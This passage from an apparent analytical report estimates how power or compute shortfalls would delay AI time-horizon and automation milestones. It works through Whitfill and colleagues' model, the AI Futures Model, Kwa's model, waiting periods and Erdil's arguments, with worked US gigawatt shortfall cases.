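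A shortage would have a different effect if software progress became self-sustaining, with better AI producing still better AI at an accelerating pace on a fixed number of chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models how this could happen. AI has to become able to do a growing share of research tasks and to do more research per chip, or the chips will support too few automated researchers. Progress sustains itself only if each doubling of total research effort produces more than one doubling of both the number of researchers the chips can support and the limit set by tasks that only humans can do. The paper's central estimates are 1.07 doublings for the number of researchers and 3.45 for the limit set by human tasks, and progress became self-sustaining in 49% of simulations.

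That figure leaves out any shortage of chips for experiments. Ho and Whitfill find that including this shortage cuts the returns to automated research by about two-thirds, leaving them too low for progress to sustain itself. Davidson disagrees, but gives only a 10% to 40% chance of a 100,000-fold rise in effective compute within a year without more hardware.

If AI did all the research and the speed of research were proportional to the number of AI researchers, a 40% loss of chips would make every stage take 1.67 times as long, so an advance that would have taken six months would take ten. The delay would be shorter if the company already had more AI researchers than it could use. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) explains that extra chips let a company run more experiments at once, but many steps still have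 to wait for earlier results. A company could also keep its AI researchers running by using chips that normally serve customers, and it would have a strong reason to do so if its models were improving that quickly.

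## How slower compute growth postpones time-horizon milestones

In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues published the most direct method for converting slower compute growth into delays in AI milestones. They assume that algorithmic progress depends entirely on computing for experiments, as do the longest delay estimates in the previous section. In their model, halving the log growth rate of a developer's research computing also halves the log growth rate of its models' time horizons. When they applied this to OpenAI's spending plans, some milestones came seven years late. Time horizons have since grown about twice as fast as the trend used in the paper, and with current figures the same method gives much shorter delays.

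### From research computing to time horizons

The model has two equations. In the first, a model's time horizon depends on its effective compute:

time horizon = F(A × C)

C is training compute, A is the gain from better algorithms, and F is a function of unknown shape. The second is the equation from economics mentioned in the previous section, which gives the pace of algorithmic progress:

yearly increase in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

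The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and E is the computing used for experiments. A larger λ means extra experiments speed up progress more. A positive β means ideas get harder to find, so each further percentage gain takes more experiments than the last. The equation leaves out both researchers and AI systems that do research.

The rule follows in four steps:

1. If 1% more effective compute lengthens the time horizon by s%, then the horizon's log growth rate is s × (g_C + g_A), where g_C and g_A are the log growth rates of training compute and algorithms.
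2. If computing for experiments grows steadily, g_A settles at λ/β times its log growth rate. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that half of any adjustment takes only months, because computing has been growing so fast.
3. If developers always divide their research computing between training and experiments in the same way, both grow at the same rate as the total, g_R.
4. The horizon's log growth rate is therefore s × (1 + λ/β) × g_R.

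Horizon growth is proportional to compute growth only if s stays constant, which requires F to be a power law. Whitfill and colleagues infer a power law from two trends. METR found that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. OpenAI's research compute also grew at a nearly constant rate, judging by its tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates.

The paper's numbers reproduce the seven-month trend. It estimates s at 0.454, so doubling the time horizon takes 4.6 times as much effective compute, and it cites an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. With these values, if research computing quadruples every year, the horizon grows 3.4-fold a year, doubling every 6.8 months.

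The two trends alone can't establish the rule. Compute and time horizons both grew steadily throughout the period, so the data don't show how horizons respond when compute growth slows. The rule depends on the second equation, which Whitfill and colleagues call contestable. They also tried a version in which researchers contribute to algorithmic progress and OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. In that version, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

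### The test on Llama and Qwen models

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether F is a power law. If it is, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for models that share the same algorithms. They used two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each with several sizes. They inferred most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They also ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

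They then fitted a line to each combination of model family and benchmark, using the same slope for all of them. The shared slope explained 91% of the remaining variation across 30 data points (an R² of 0.906). The largest models fell somewhat below their lines, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the largest models with too little for their size. Adjusting for this raised R² to 0.949.

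The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude of training compute, but it is based on only two model families. Some flattening remained at the top of the range, and a curve with diminishing returns fitted slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. An extra parameter nearly always improves a fit, so the improvement is weak evidence for diminishing returns. The models all date from 2024, when even the best had time horizons of less than an hour, but the forecasts concern tasks that take weeks.

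The test also holds algorithms fixed, so it provides no evidence about the second equation, which accounts for almost half of the horizon growth in the calculation above. The paper's estimate that algorithms become 3.5 times as efficient each year also relies on the slope from these two families, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 37 times.

### Milestones delayed by two to seven years

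Whitfill and colleagues projected compute growth from OpenAI's forecast of its spending through 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that the amount of compute each dollar buys would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate, and that growth after 2030 would stay at the rate planned for 2029–2030. In this projection, OpenAI's compute follows its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

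| Milestone | Returns to training compute | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% success | constant | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% success | constant | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% success | constant | 7 years |
| One-week tasks at 50% success | diminishing | 7 years |

Harder milestones slip more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after growth slows:

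delay = doublings left when growth slows × extra time per doubling

A working month is about 167 hours, which is 2.1 doublings of a 40-hour week. The delay is two years longer for one-month tasks than for one-week tasks, so each doubling during the slowdown must take about a year longer than the seven months it used to take. Milestones that models reach before the slowdown aren't delayed.

The delay is longer at 80% success for the same reason. A model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon, so more doublings remain when growth slows. If returns diminish, each doubling also requires a larger increase in compute than the one before, which takes longer to reach when growth is slow. Whitfill and colleagues therefore consider their main estimates a lower bound if returns diminish and an upper bound if returns increase.

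### Horizons have grown faster than the model allows

The 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 means that time horizons grow roughly tenfold a year. Their log growth rate has almost doubled, so under the paper's rule, that of computing should have almost doubled too. If computing grew fourfold a year before, it would now have to grow about 15-fold a year. OpenAI and Anthropic have only roughly quadrupled their computing in 2026.

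The horizon is also longer than the old trend implied. METR puts the horizon of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months, the best models would have reached about 10 hours by November 2026, but they reached 27 hours.

The assumption of a constant growth rate was already doubtful when the paper came out in November 2025. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the time-horizon doubling time had fallen from about 210 days historically to 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

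Measurement error probably explains little of the change. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, though the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large would shift a milestone by about four months at the current pace. But METR may have recruited stronger people for its harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler could not test whether that distorts the doubling time.

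Another possible distortion would make the acceleration look too small. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models had passed this easy range by early 2025, so horizon growth should then have slowed rather than accelerated. The finding also counts against a strict power law, since the same increase in compute would lengthen the horizon more in some ranges than in others.

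### What could explain the faster growth

Reinforcement learning is one likely cause. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI capability around the time of the first reasoning models in 2024. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can check the answers, as in programming and mathematics. In the paper's terms, a new training method raised A faster than growth in experiments alone would have. If most of that gain came from adopting the method, horizon growth should slow again once developers have exhausted it.

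AI systems that do research are another candidate. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that algorithmic progress would have to be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. The paper's own figures give a similar answer. If s is 0.454 and compute grows fourfold a year, algorithms must become about 40 times as efficient each year for the doubling time to be 3.6 months, a log growth rate almost three times the old one.

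Cotra estimates that this would take a roughly tenfold speedup of researchers' work, and Anthropic's staff informally reported a 12-fold speedup. A change this large in research labor would violate the paper's second equation, in which only experiments matter. However, METR said AI probably drove much of the gain but cited no decisive evidence, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Mowshowitz says that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. That analysis might have shown whether experiments were running short of compute.

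The cause matters because it determines how long a slowdown in compute growth would delay each milestone. The table shows the delay if the log growth rate of compute halves at the start of 2028. It counts a working year as 2,000 hours. Every row starts from a time horizon of 27 hours in November 2026 except the first, which continues the old trend from GPT-5.

| Assumption | Doubling time before and after (months) | Delay of one-month tasks (months) | Delay of one-year tasks (months) |
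|---|---|---|---|
| The old trend had continued | 7 → 14 | 15 | 40 |
| The faster growth ends now | 7 → 14 | 5 | 30 |
| Horizons now respond twice as strongly to computing | 3.6 → 7.2 | 0 | 9 |
| The extra growth does not depend on computing | 3.6 → 4.9 | 0 | 3 |

At the current pace, models reach one-month tasks around September 2027, before the slowdown begins. Even for one-year tasks, the delay is at most nine months unless the faster growth ends. The last row is probably too optimistic, because AI systems that do research need chips too.

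Delays would be longer for work outside the benchmark. METR's newest tests include tasks that require judgment, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that estimated METR horizons at 80% success were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's.

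The 33-fold gap between models' horizons on the benchmark and on OpenAI's internal work is about five doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach a given horizon on the internal work a year and a half after reaching it on the benchmark. If compute growth had halved by the time they reached it on the benchmark, and horizon growth with it, those five doublings would take three years instead. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon has grown more slowly than the benchmark trend, which would lengthen both waits.

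### OpenAI has revised its spending plans

The spending plan behind the forecast is also out of date. The Information's headline in September 2025 put OpenAI's computing costs at $350 billion. By February 2026, OpenAI's target was about $600 billion. *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) covered the next reported increase, to $750 billion, in July. The $856 billion plan mentioned earlier dates from the same month.

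The delay depends on how fast spending grows each year, and the later plans still imply a sharp slowdown. The $856 billion plan requires spending to grow by about 65% a year after tripling in 2026. If the smaller totals cover the same years, $600 billion requires growth of about 45% a year and $750 billion about 57%. If each dollar also buys 40% more computing every year, the log growth rate of OpenAI's computing would fall to between 49% and 58% of its 2026 level.

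The paper's rule, applied to these plans, gives much shorter delays than the paper originally estimated. If horizon growth slowed in proportion to compute growth from January 2027, each doubling would take 6.2 to 7.3 months instead of 3.6. AI would then be able to do one-month tasks six to eight months late, in the spring of 2028, and one-year tasks 15 to 22 months late, around 2030. These estimates assume that horizons would otherwise keep doubling every 3.6 months, which would require OpenAI to keep tripling its spending every year.

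OpenAI may spend less than the $856 billion it plans. Analysts at the research firm Bernstein estimate that its disclosed contracts total $614 billion through 2030 (杨, 2026, *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*), and they expect annual spending under those contracts to peak at $184 billion in 2031. OpenAI can sign more contracts, but its plan also assumes that revenue will rise from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, as Stan reports.

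### When a power shortfall would have the same effect

The slowdown in the paper comes from OpenAI's spending plans, not an electricity shortage. A power shortfall would delay milestones in the same way only under certain conditions.

To cause a multi-year delay, a power shortfall would have to slow the growth of computing year after year. In the paper's model, a one-time loss of 40% of computing would eventually cause only the 6.7-month delay from the previous section. The paper projects multi-year delays because it assumes that slow growth continues after 2030.

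To delay the milestones, the shortfall would also have to reduce research computing. The paper's figures for OpenAI leave out the chips that answer users' requests, so a developer that cut only its service to users would keep its time horizons on schedule, at least until the lost revenue affected its research budget. A developer could also move chips from experiments to training. The paper's version with diminishing returns assumes that training uses a tenth of research computing, so doubling that share would reduce experiments by only 11%. By the paper's equations, this would make up for losing about a quarter of all research computing, but a developer could not repeat it every year. The equations may also understate the value of experiments, since developers choose to devote so much computing to them.

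The shortfall causes a delay only if it also holds computing below what companies could otherwise have paid for. If OpenAI's budget already limits its computing to 1.9-fold growth a year, a power limit at the same rate adds no delay. In practice, the two limits are hard to separate, because OpenAI's spending plan may already allow for some power delays. Bernstein's analysts warn that late data centers could postpone OpenAI's spending. Broadcom, which is making OpenAI's first custom chip, says that land, power and buildings will determine when the capacity arrives, according to 鲍 and 张 in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足”*.

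Even a developer whose power stopped growing could eventually increase its computing by 40% a year by replacing old chips, as an earlier section showed. On a log scale, that is about a quarter as fast as quadrupling every year. If the growth of time horizons slowed in proportion, they would double about every 15 months instead of every 3.6.

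## What timeline models predict when compute is cut

The model behind the delays of two to seven years leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up AI research. Other forecasters include this effect, and some of them now expect AI to take over that research in 2027, before a power shortage in 2028 could delay it.

### How a compute-based model finds a date

A compute-based timeline model starts with a guess at how much effective compute a milestone requires. It then projects how fast developers' effective compute will grow and finds the date when the two meet. If growth is steady,

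years to the milestone = ln(required ÷ current effective compute) ÷ (g_C + g_A)

Suppose a milestone requires 1,000 times today's effective compute, and each year computing grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become 3.5 times as efficient. The milestone is then 3.2 years away. If only the log growth rate of computing halves, the milestone is delayed by 10 months. If the log growth rate of algorithmic efficiency halves too, the total delay is 3.2 years.

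The estimate of how much computing the milestone requires is the weakest part of the calculation. If it is ten times too low, the milestone in this example comes about a year later than forecast. A one-time loss of 40% of computing delays the milestone by only three months, if algorithms keep improving as before. A model that forecasts the date poorly can therefore still give a useful estimate of the delay, because the delay depends mainly on growth rates.

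Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated the computing required for transformative AI from how much it would take to train a model about as powerful as the human brain. It projected the supply of computing from how much money developers would spend and how many FLOP each dollar would buy. Its median date for transformative AI was 2050.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023) based its estimate on text instead of the brain. It estimated how much training a model would need before a human judge had to read about as much as a scientific paper to tell its writing from an expert's. The supply of compute again equals spending times FLOP per dollar, and spending on one training run is capped at a share of world output. The median date was 2029, but the 90th percentile was 2084. Algorithms improve on a fixed schedule in this model, so a cut in compute does not slow them and causes the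 shortest of the delays described earlier.

Tom Davidson's takeoff model added a feedback loop in which research speeds up as AI takes over more research tasks. Compute therefore matters for training models, running experiments and running the AI researchers. The model divides AI research into many tasks and estimates how much more effective compute an AI needs to do all of them than to do 20% of them. Davidson's original settings gave a date around 2040, and newer data on computing and algorithms moved it to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

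None of the three models includes electricity. To represent a power shortage, a user has to lower the spending or the FLOP each dollar buys.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project released its model in December 2025 and has revised it several times since. The model dates a series of milestones:

- Automated Coder: the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
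- Superhuman AI Researcher: the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI: AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all mental work.
- Superintelligence: AI is further above the best humans than they are above the typical professional, by a factor of two.

The model runs as a loop:

1. The developer divides its computing in fixed proportions between training, experiments and AI coders.
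2. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of the coding.
3. Coding labor and computing together determine how many experiments the developer can run. Extra labor only partly makes up for missing chips.
4. The value of those experiments depends on "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting them. AI gradually gets better at this too.
5. The results make software more efficient, though each gain is harder to find than the last. Better software and more training compute raise effective compute, and the loop starts again.

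A cut in computing directly affects training, experiments and AI coders, and affects everything else through those three. The effect on experiments is less than proportional because the default settings raise computing for experiments to the power of 0.65. A 40% cut therefore counts as a 28% cut, and labor reduces the effect further.

The model uses a fixed projection in which the supply of computing grows about 2.8-fold a year, and faster AI progress does not change that projection, according to ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*. Growth then slows to roughly a doubling each year around 2030. The projection's designers named energy, chip production and investment among the limits that could slow growth, so subtracting a forecast power shortfall from the projection may count some of the shortfall twice.

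### How its dates have moved

The forecasters combine the model's output with their own judgment. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier by more than a year, mainly because time horizons had grown faster than expected. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them earlier again in August. The table gives the median dates for the Automated Coder.

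| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made the next, larger revision in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, in response to METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed. They calculated that AI accounted for a 1.7-fold speedup. Even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. They all now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and their estimates of the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

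In the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speedup, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. These forecasts rely heavily on METR's partly redacted report and are sensitive to assumptions about what is hard for AI. When ronbodkin changed one assumption, so that AI learns more slowly to judge whether a research result has real value, the date for Top-Expert-Dominating AI moved from June 2027 to February 2029.

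If the November forecasts are right, a power shortage that starts in 2028 would come too late to delay the automation of AI research, but it could still slow the progress that follows. In the December 2025 version, better research taste alone was enough to make progress accelerate in 38% of Lifland's simulations. With the median settings, it was not enough, and each doubling of research speed took 20% longer than the one before unless coding or computing also improved. In that case, a chip shortage would lengthen the time between automated AI research and superintelligence.

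### Slower compute in the AI Futures Model

The model's history shows roughly how much its dates depend on compute. The December 2025 version predicted that coding would be automated in 2031, about five years later than the group's previous model did. Slower projected growth in compute and staff accounted for about one of those years. Another year came from counting compute for experiments as an input to research, which the earlier model had left out.

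Slower compute growth also matters after coding has been automated. One user of the model changed the parameter that governs how quickly time horizons grow, which delayed the Automated Coder to around 2040. Getting from there to superintelligence took more than four years instead of 2.7. Other settings that delayed the Automated Coder to a similar date produced a similar interval, which suggests that the main cause was the slower growth of compute by 2040.

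The closest case to a power shortage is a proposed limit on research computing. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest that companies devote at most 15% of their computing to making AI more capable, starting in January 2027. Their example company devotes 64% before the limit, so it would lose 77% of its research computing. They roughly estimate that the limit would delay the takeoff of self-improving AI by a year.

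That estimate is consistent with the formulas for a one-time loss. If compute grows 2.8-fold a year and algorithms improve 3.5-fold, a 77% loss of compute causes a delay of about eight to 17 months. If the delay scales with the logarithm of the fraction of compute remaining, a one-year delay for a 77% loss implies about four months for a 40% loss. A power shortage would have to begin as early as the proposed limit to delay the same milestones by this much.

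### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Thomas Kwa built a smaller model because the AI Futures Model had 33 parameters, was hard to understand, and was too sensitive to one parameter. That parameter determines whether each doubling of the time horizon takes more or less effective compute than the last. Kwa reported in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* that changing it could move the date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. No one knows its value, partly because it is unclear what a time horizon of several years would mean.

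Lifland and colleagues accepted much of this criticism in August. They added two other ways to estimate the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires, one based on revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. All three methods gave similar dates. This makes the date more credible, although the same people chose the settings for all three.

Kwa's model has one main equation:

yearly increase in S = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

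S is software efficiency, L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. If AI does 90% of the tasks, researchers can concentrate on the remaining 10%, so each of those tasks gets ten times as much human labor. The exponents α and ζ set how much labor and compute contribute, and β again sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. As effective compute (C × S) grows, f rises along an S-shaped curve that never quite reaches 100%.

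Kwa assumes that computing grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, after which growth gradually slows from a doubling in 2030 to 25% in 2058. The median simulation reaches 99% automation of AI research in the second half of 2032. The result depends most on β and on how quickly capability gains turn into automation. The model takes the supply of computing as given, but this input is easy to change.

The next table shows what happens when it does change. The calculation uses the midpoint of each of Kwa's parameter ranges. This puts 90% automation in early 2029 and 99% in early 2033, close to Kwa's median.

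| Change starting in January 2028 | Delay of 90% automation | Delay of 99% automation |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of computing disappears, then growth is normal | 6 months | 9 months |
| Log growth rate of computing halves for two years | 7 months | 14 months |
| Log growth rate of computing halves permanently | 7 months | about 4 years |

The 40% loss causes a longer delay at the later milestone because computing is growing more slowly by then, so the lost computing takes longer to replace. Halving growth for two years leaves developers with 56% less computing at the start of 2030, and they never recover the difference. Only the permanent slowdown causes a delay of several years, though it delays 90% automation by only seven months.

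The six-month figure may be slightly too high. In Kwa's equations, the automated share falls as soon as compute falls, but a developer that loses chips still has the models it has already trained. Kwa's model also leaves out research taste, which could shorten the later delays if AI became far better than people at choosing experiments.

Kwa expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress "hits a wall" or someone deliberately slows it. Progress could stall this way if growth in computing and staff slowed around 2030 and new methods were lacking. A permanent power limit would contribute to such a stall. In the last row of the table, 99% automation comes in 2037.

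Historical data are of little help in checking such results. Kwa notes that data from before 2026 would probably not test the model, because AI did so little research before 2025. Data on other technologies have a similar limitation. In 2013, Nagy and colleagues compared two rules for forecasting the cost of 62 technologies, one based on time and the other on cumulative production. Both worked almost equally well, because production had usually grown at a steady rate. As with time horizons, such data cannot show what a slowdown would do.

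### A six-week delay and a 60-day wait

Two recent calculations appear to contradict each other. Lifland estimates that a six-week (42-day) pretraining delay, which Anthropic has now announced for its next model, would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Anthropic's chief executive has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model for research. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the shorter wait with the AI Futures Project's latest model and found that it would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days.

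The difference becomes clearer with an example. Suppose a new model would let a company do research twice as fast, but the company may not use it for 60 days. It carries on with its older model and completes work that would have taken 30 days with the new one. It has lost 30 days, not 60. In general,

days lost per model = wait × (1 − old research speed ÷ new research speed)

The loss recurs with every improvement. If improvements come in many small steps, the total loss is roughly the wait multiplied by the natural logarithm of the total speedup. If a company's research becomes ten times as fast on the way to superintelligence, it would lose about 138 days with a 60-day wait and 32 days with a 14-day wait. Gould and Bostock's simulations give 126 and 37 days.

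Later milestones slip further for the same reason. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher by about two weeks and Top-Expert-Dominating AI by about four. AI speeds up research more between the two milestones than before the first, so each day with an older model adds more delay.

Anthropic's six-week delay happens once. In the meantime, the company can continue its research with the models it already has and use any better methods it finds in the postponed run. By the formula above, it would lose two to three days if the new model made research only 5% to 7% faster. A new generation of models could easily speed up research by more than that, which fits Lifland's view that the two-to-three-day figure is slightly too low.

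The two results also differ partly because they use different milestones. One calculation estimates when dangerous capabilities will arrive, and the other estimates when superintelligence will arrive, which is later and leaves more time for losses to accumulate.

### Chips that are missing

A power shortage differs from both cases because it reduces how much computing gets done. Some chips have no electricity, or are never ordered. During Anthropic's delay, its chips can still run experiments or serve customers, and a company that waits to use its new model also keeps using all its chips.

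If all the industry's new data centers opened six weeks late, milestones would eventually come 18 to 42 days late at the growth rates used above, depending on how much algorithmic progress slowed. Postponing one training run by six weeks would lose only two to three days.

A power shortage is most like the limit on research computing in its timing. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) expect such a limit to slow research immediately, while waiting periods have more effect over the long term. But the limit would move chips from research to customers and safety work, where they would still earn money or be useful. In a shortage, a developer would instead want to move chips from customers to research.

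A company may have few chips to move from serving customers to research. In Larsen and Dean's example, customers get only 19% of the company's computing, so if it lost a fifth of its chips, it could not fully protect its research even by cutting off every customer. The example is illustrative, and a company that used more of its chips to serve customers could move more of them to research.

A national shortage would also affect most large developers at once, though not equally. When only Anthropic postpones a training run, OpenAI and Google can continue theirs, so even the delay of two to three days may not apply to the frontier as a whole.

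### If computing is only one of the limits

Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, argued for much longer timelines in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (April 2025). He gave a median of about 20 years until AI could do all remote work, with a 30% chance that it would take ten years or less.

One argument compares Nvidia's revenue with the wages paid for remote work worldwide, which Erdil estimated at around $20 trillion a year. Nvidia's revenue would reach that amount in seven or eight years if it kept growing exponentially, but such growth rarely lasts. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s before growth slowed tenfold.

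The other arguments concern research. Erdil thinks a researcher's job is about as hard to automate as remote work in general, because it involves much more than writing code. Even with unlimited AI labor, research would soon run short of real-world data and chips for experiments. Erdil therefore gave only about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would become ten times as fast within a decade while the world's stock of chips at most doubled.

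On this view, a power shortage could matter less than it does in the AI Futures Model. If data or slow business adoption holds AI back, gaining or losing some chips would make little difference. A three-year shortage would also leave well over a decade to catch up.

Other parts of Erdil's argument make computing more important. Erdil believes that most major software advances take chips to discover and work only at large scale, so a developer that lost chips would also make less algorithmic progress. Lost computing would also take longer to replace, because in Erdil's scenario the world's AI computing grows about 2,500-fold in 20 years, or only 48% a year. At that rate, a 40% loss that companies never made up would cause a delay of about 16 months.

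Events since 2025 have favored the shorter timelines. The AI Futures Project noted that Anthropic's revenue was still growing about tenfold a year by early 2026, and METR's estimate suggests that AI was speeding up research by the autumn. Erdil could still be right, because a twofold speedup is much smaller than a tenfold one, and rapid progress in software work may not carry over to all other desk work.

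Erdil also expects that automating all remote work will take at least as much computing as the human brains that do it now. The 2,500-fold growth would bring the world's chips to about 10^25 FLOP per second, Erdil's rough figure for all human brains combined. Doing that much computing on Nvidia's Rubin chips with 16-bit numbers would require about 8,750 GW, nearly seven times the capacity of all US power plants. If chips did 28% more computing per watt each year, the same computing would take about 2,500 GW in 2031 and 63 GW in 2046. Power could therefore be a severe obstacle to automating all remote work within five years but a minor one on Erdil's schedule.

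## Four shortfalls worked through in months

If US data centers are 25 GW short of power in 2028, frontier AI would come about two and a half to six months late, provided that power then grows as fast as it would have without the shortfall. If power grows more slowly, the delay could exceed two years. These figures are an illustration that combines the formulas from earlier sections, not a published forecast. The calculation has three inputs:

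- US data centers want 69 GW of new power from 2025 to 2028, as Morgan Stanley forecast in November 2025.
- Without a shortfall, computing grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown since 2024.
- Algorithms become 3.5 times as efficient each year, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate.

The first two inputs come from different forecasters but are consistent. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW. It also says the world's stock of AI computing tripled that year, so if efficiency improved by 40%, the chips needed about 14 GW at the start of 2025. With 60% of them in the United States, the country started that year with about 8 GW. Adding 69 GW would bring it to 77 GW at the end of 2028, so power would grow 1.76-fold a year and computing about 2.5-fold.

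On this path, the country would have about 25 GW of AI data centers at the end of 2026. Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power, or 19 to 24 GW with cooling and other overhead. The comparison is rough because some of these sites are abroad and the list omits many smaller ones, but it shows no sign of a large gap so far.

### The four cases

In the first three cases, companies lose part of the 69 GW in 2028, and computing then grows 2.5-fold a year from the lower level. Two of the gaps, 13 GW and 44 GW, are Morgan Stanley's figures after and before workarounds, as reported in *Morgan Stanley sees up to 20% shortage of US power*. The third, 25 GW, lies between them. It leaves companies with 44 of the 69 GW they wanted:

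ln(69 ÷ 44) = 0.450

shortest delay = 0.450 ÷ (0.916 + 1.253) = 0.207 years, or 2.5 months

longest delay = 0.450 ÷ 0.916 = 0.491 years, or 5.9 months

The shortest delay assumes that the shortage has no effect on algorithmic progress, and the longest assumes that algorithms slow in proportion to computing.

In the fourth case, a milestone is four years away and a lasting power limit halves the log growth rate of computing. If algorithms keep improving at the same rate, the combined log growth rate falls from 2.169 to 1.711, and the milestone takes 4 × 2.169 ÷ 1.711, or 5.1 years. If the rate of algorithmic improvement also halves, the milestone takes eight years.

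| Case | Share of new power available | Shortest delay (months) | Longest delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 GW missing | 81% | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 25 GW missing | 64% | 2.5 | 5.9 |
| 44 GW missing | 36% | 5.6 | 13.3 |
| Log growth of computing halves | not applicable | 13 | 48 |

The 44 GW case is the only one-time loss that could delay frontier AI by more than a year. It is also the least likely of the three, because it assumes that none of the workarounds supplies any power, and some developers already run data centers on turbines.

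Later forecasts change the results less than their gigawatt figures suggest, because the delay depends on the share of demand that goes unmet. Morgan Stanley's February 2026 forecast of a 49 GW gap gives a delay of 6 to 14 months, less than a month longer than the 44 GW case. The bank's October forecast put the gap at 32 GW, up from the original 13 GW, but demand had also risen, to about 94 GW, so the unmet share is 34% and the delay is 2.3 to 5.5 months. The 25 GW case is therefore close to the October forecast.

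### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table starts from the 25 GW case and changes one assumption in each row.

| Change | Shortest delay (months) | Longest delay (months) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 5.9 |
| Count the 8 GW fleet from before 2025 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| Switch off the oldest chips first | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Lose the newest chips | 3.2 | 7.6 |
| Cut service to users by half | 1.7 | 4.1 |
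| 15% fewer chips arrive | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| Power grows 30% a year afterward (milestone due two years later) | 7.0 | 22 |

The basic calculation leaves out the data centers that were running before 2025. Including them makes the missing power 25 of 77 GW instead of 25 of 69 GW, which shortens the longest delay by less than a month. The effect is even smaller if the old chips in those data centers do little computing per watt.

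Many servers in existing data centers store files or run websites and could not train a frontier model, so it would be a mistake to count every data center as AI capacity. Canary Media cites a report that US data centers used nearly 313 TWh in 2025, an average of 36 GW. Counting all of that as AI capacity would reduce the longest delay to 3.6 months.

In a power shortfall, owners could switch off their older chips and run new ones on all the power this frees. On the path to 77 GW, chips installed before 2027 would use about 25 GW at the end of 2028 but do only 17% of the computing, if each year's chips are 40% more efficient than the last. Newer chips already on the market are also more efficient. According to Epoch AI's sales data, Google's TPU v6e, which first shipped two years after Nvidia's H100, does about 1.7 times as much computing per watt of chip power.

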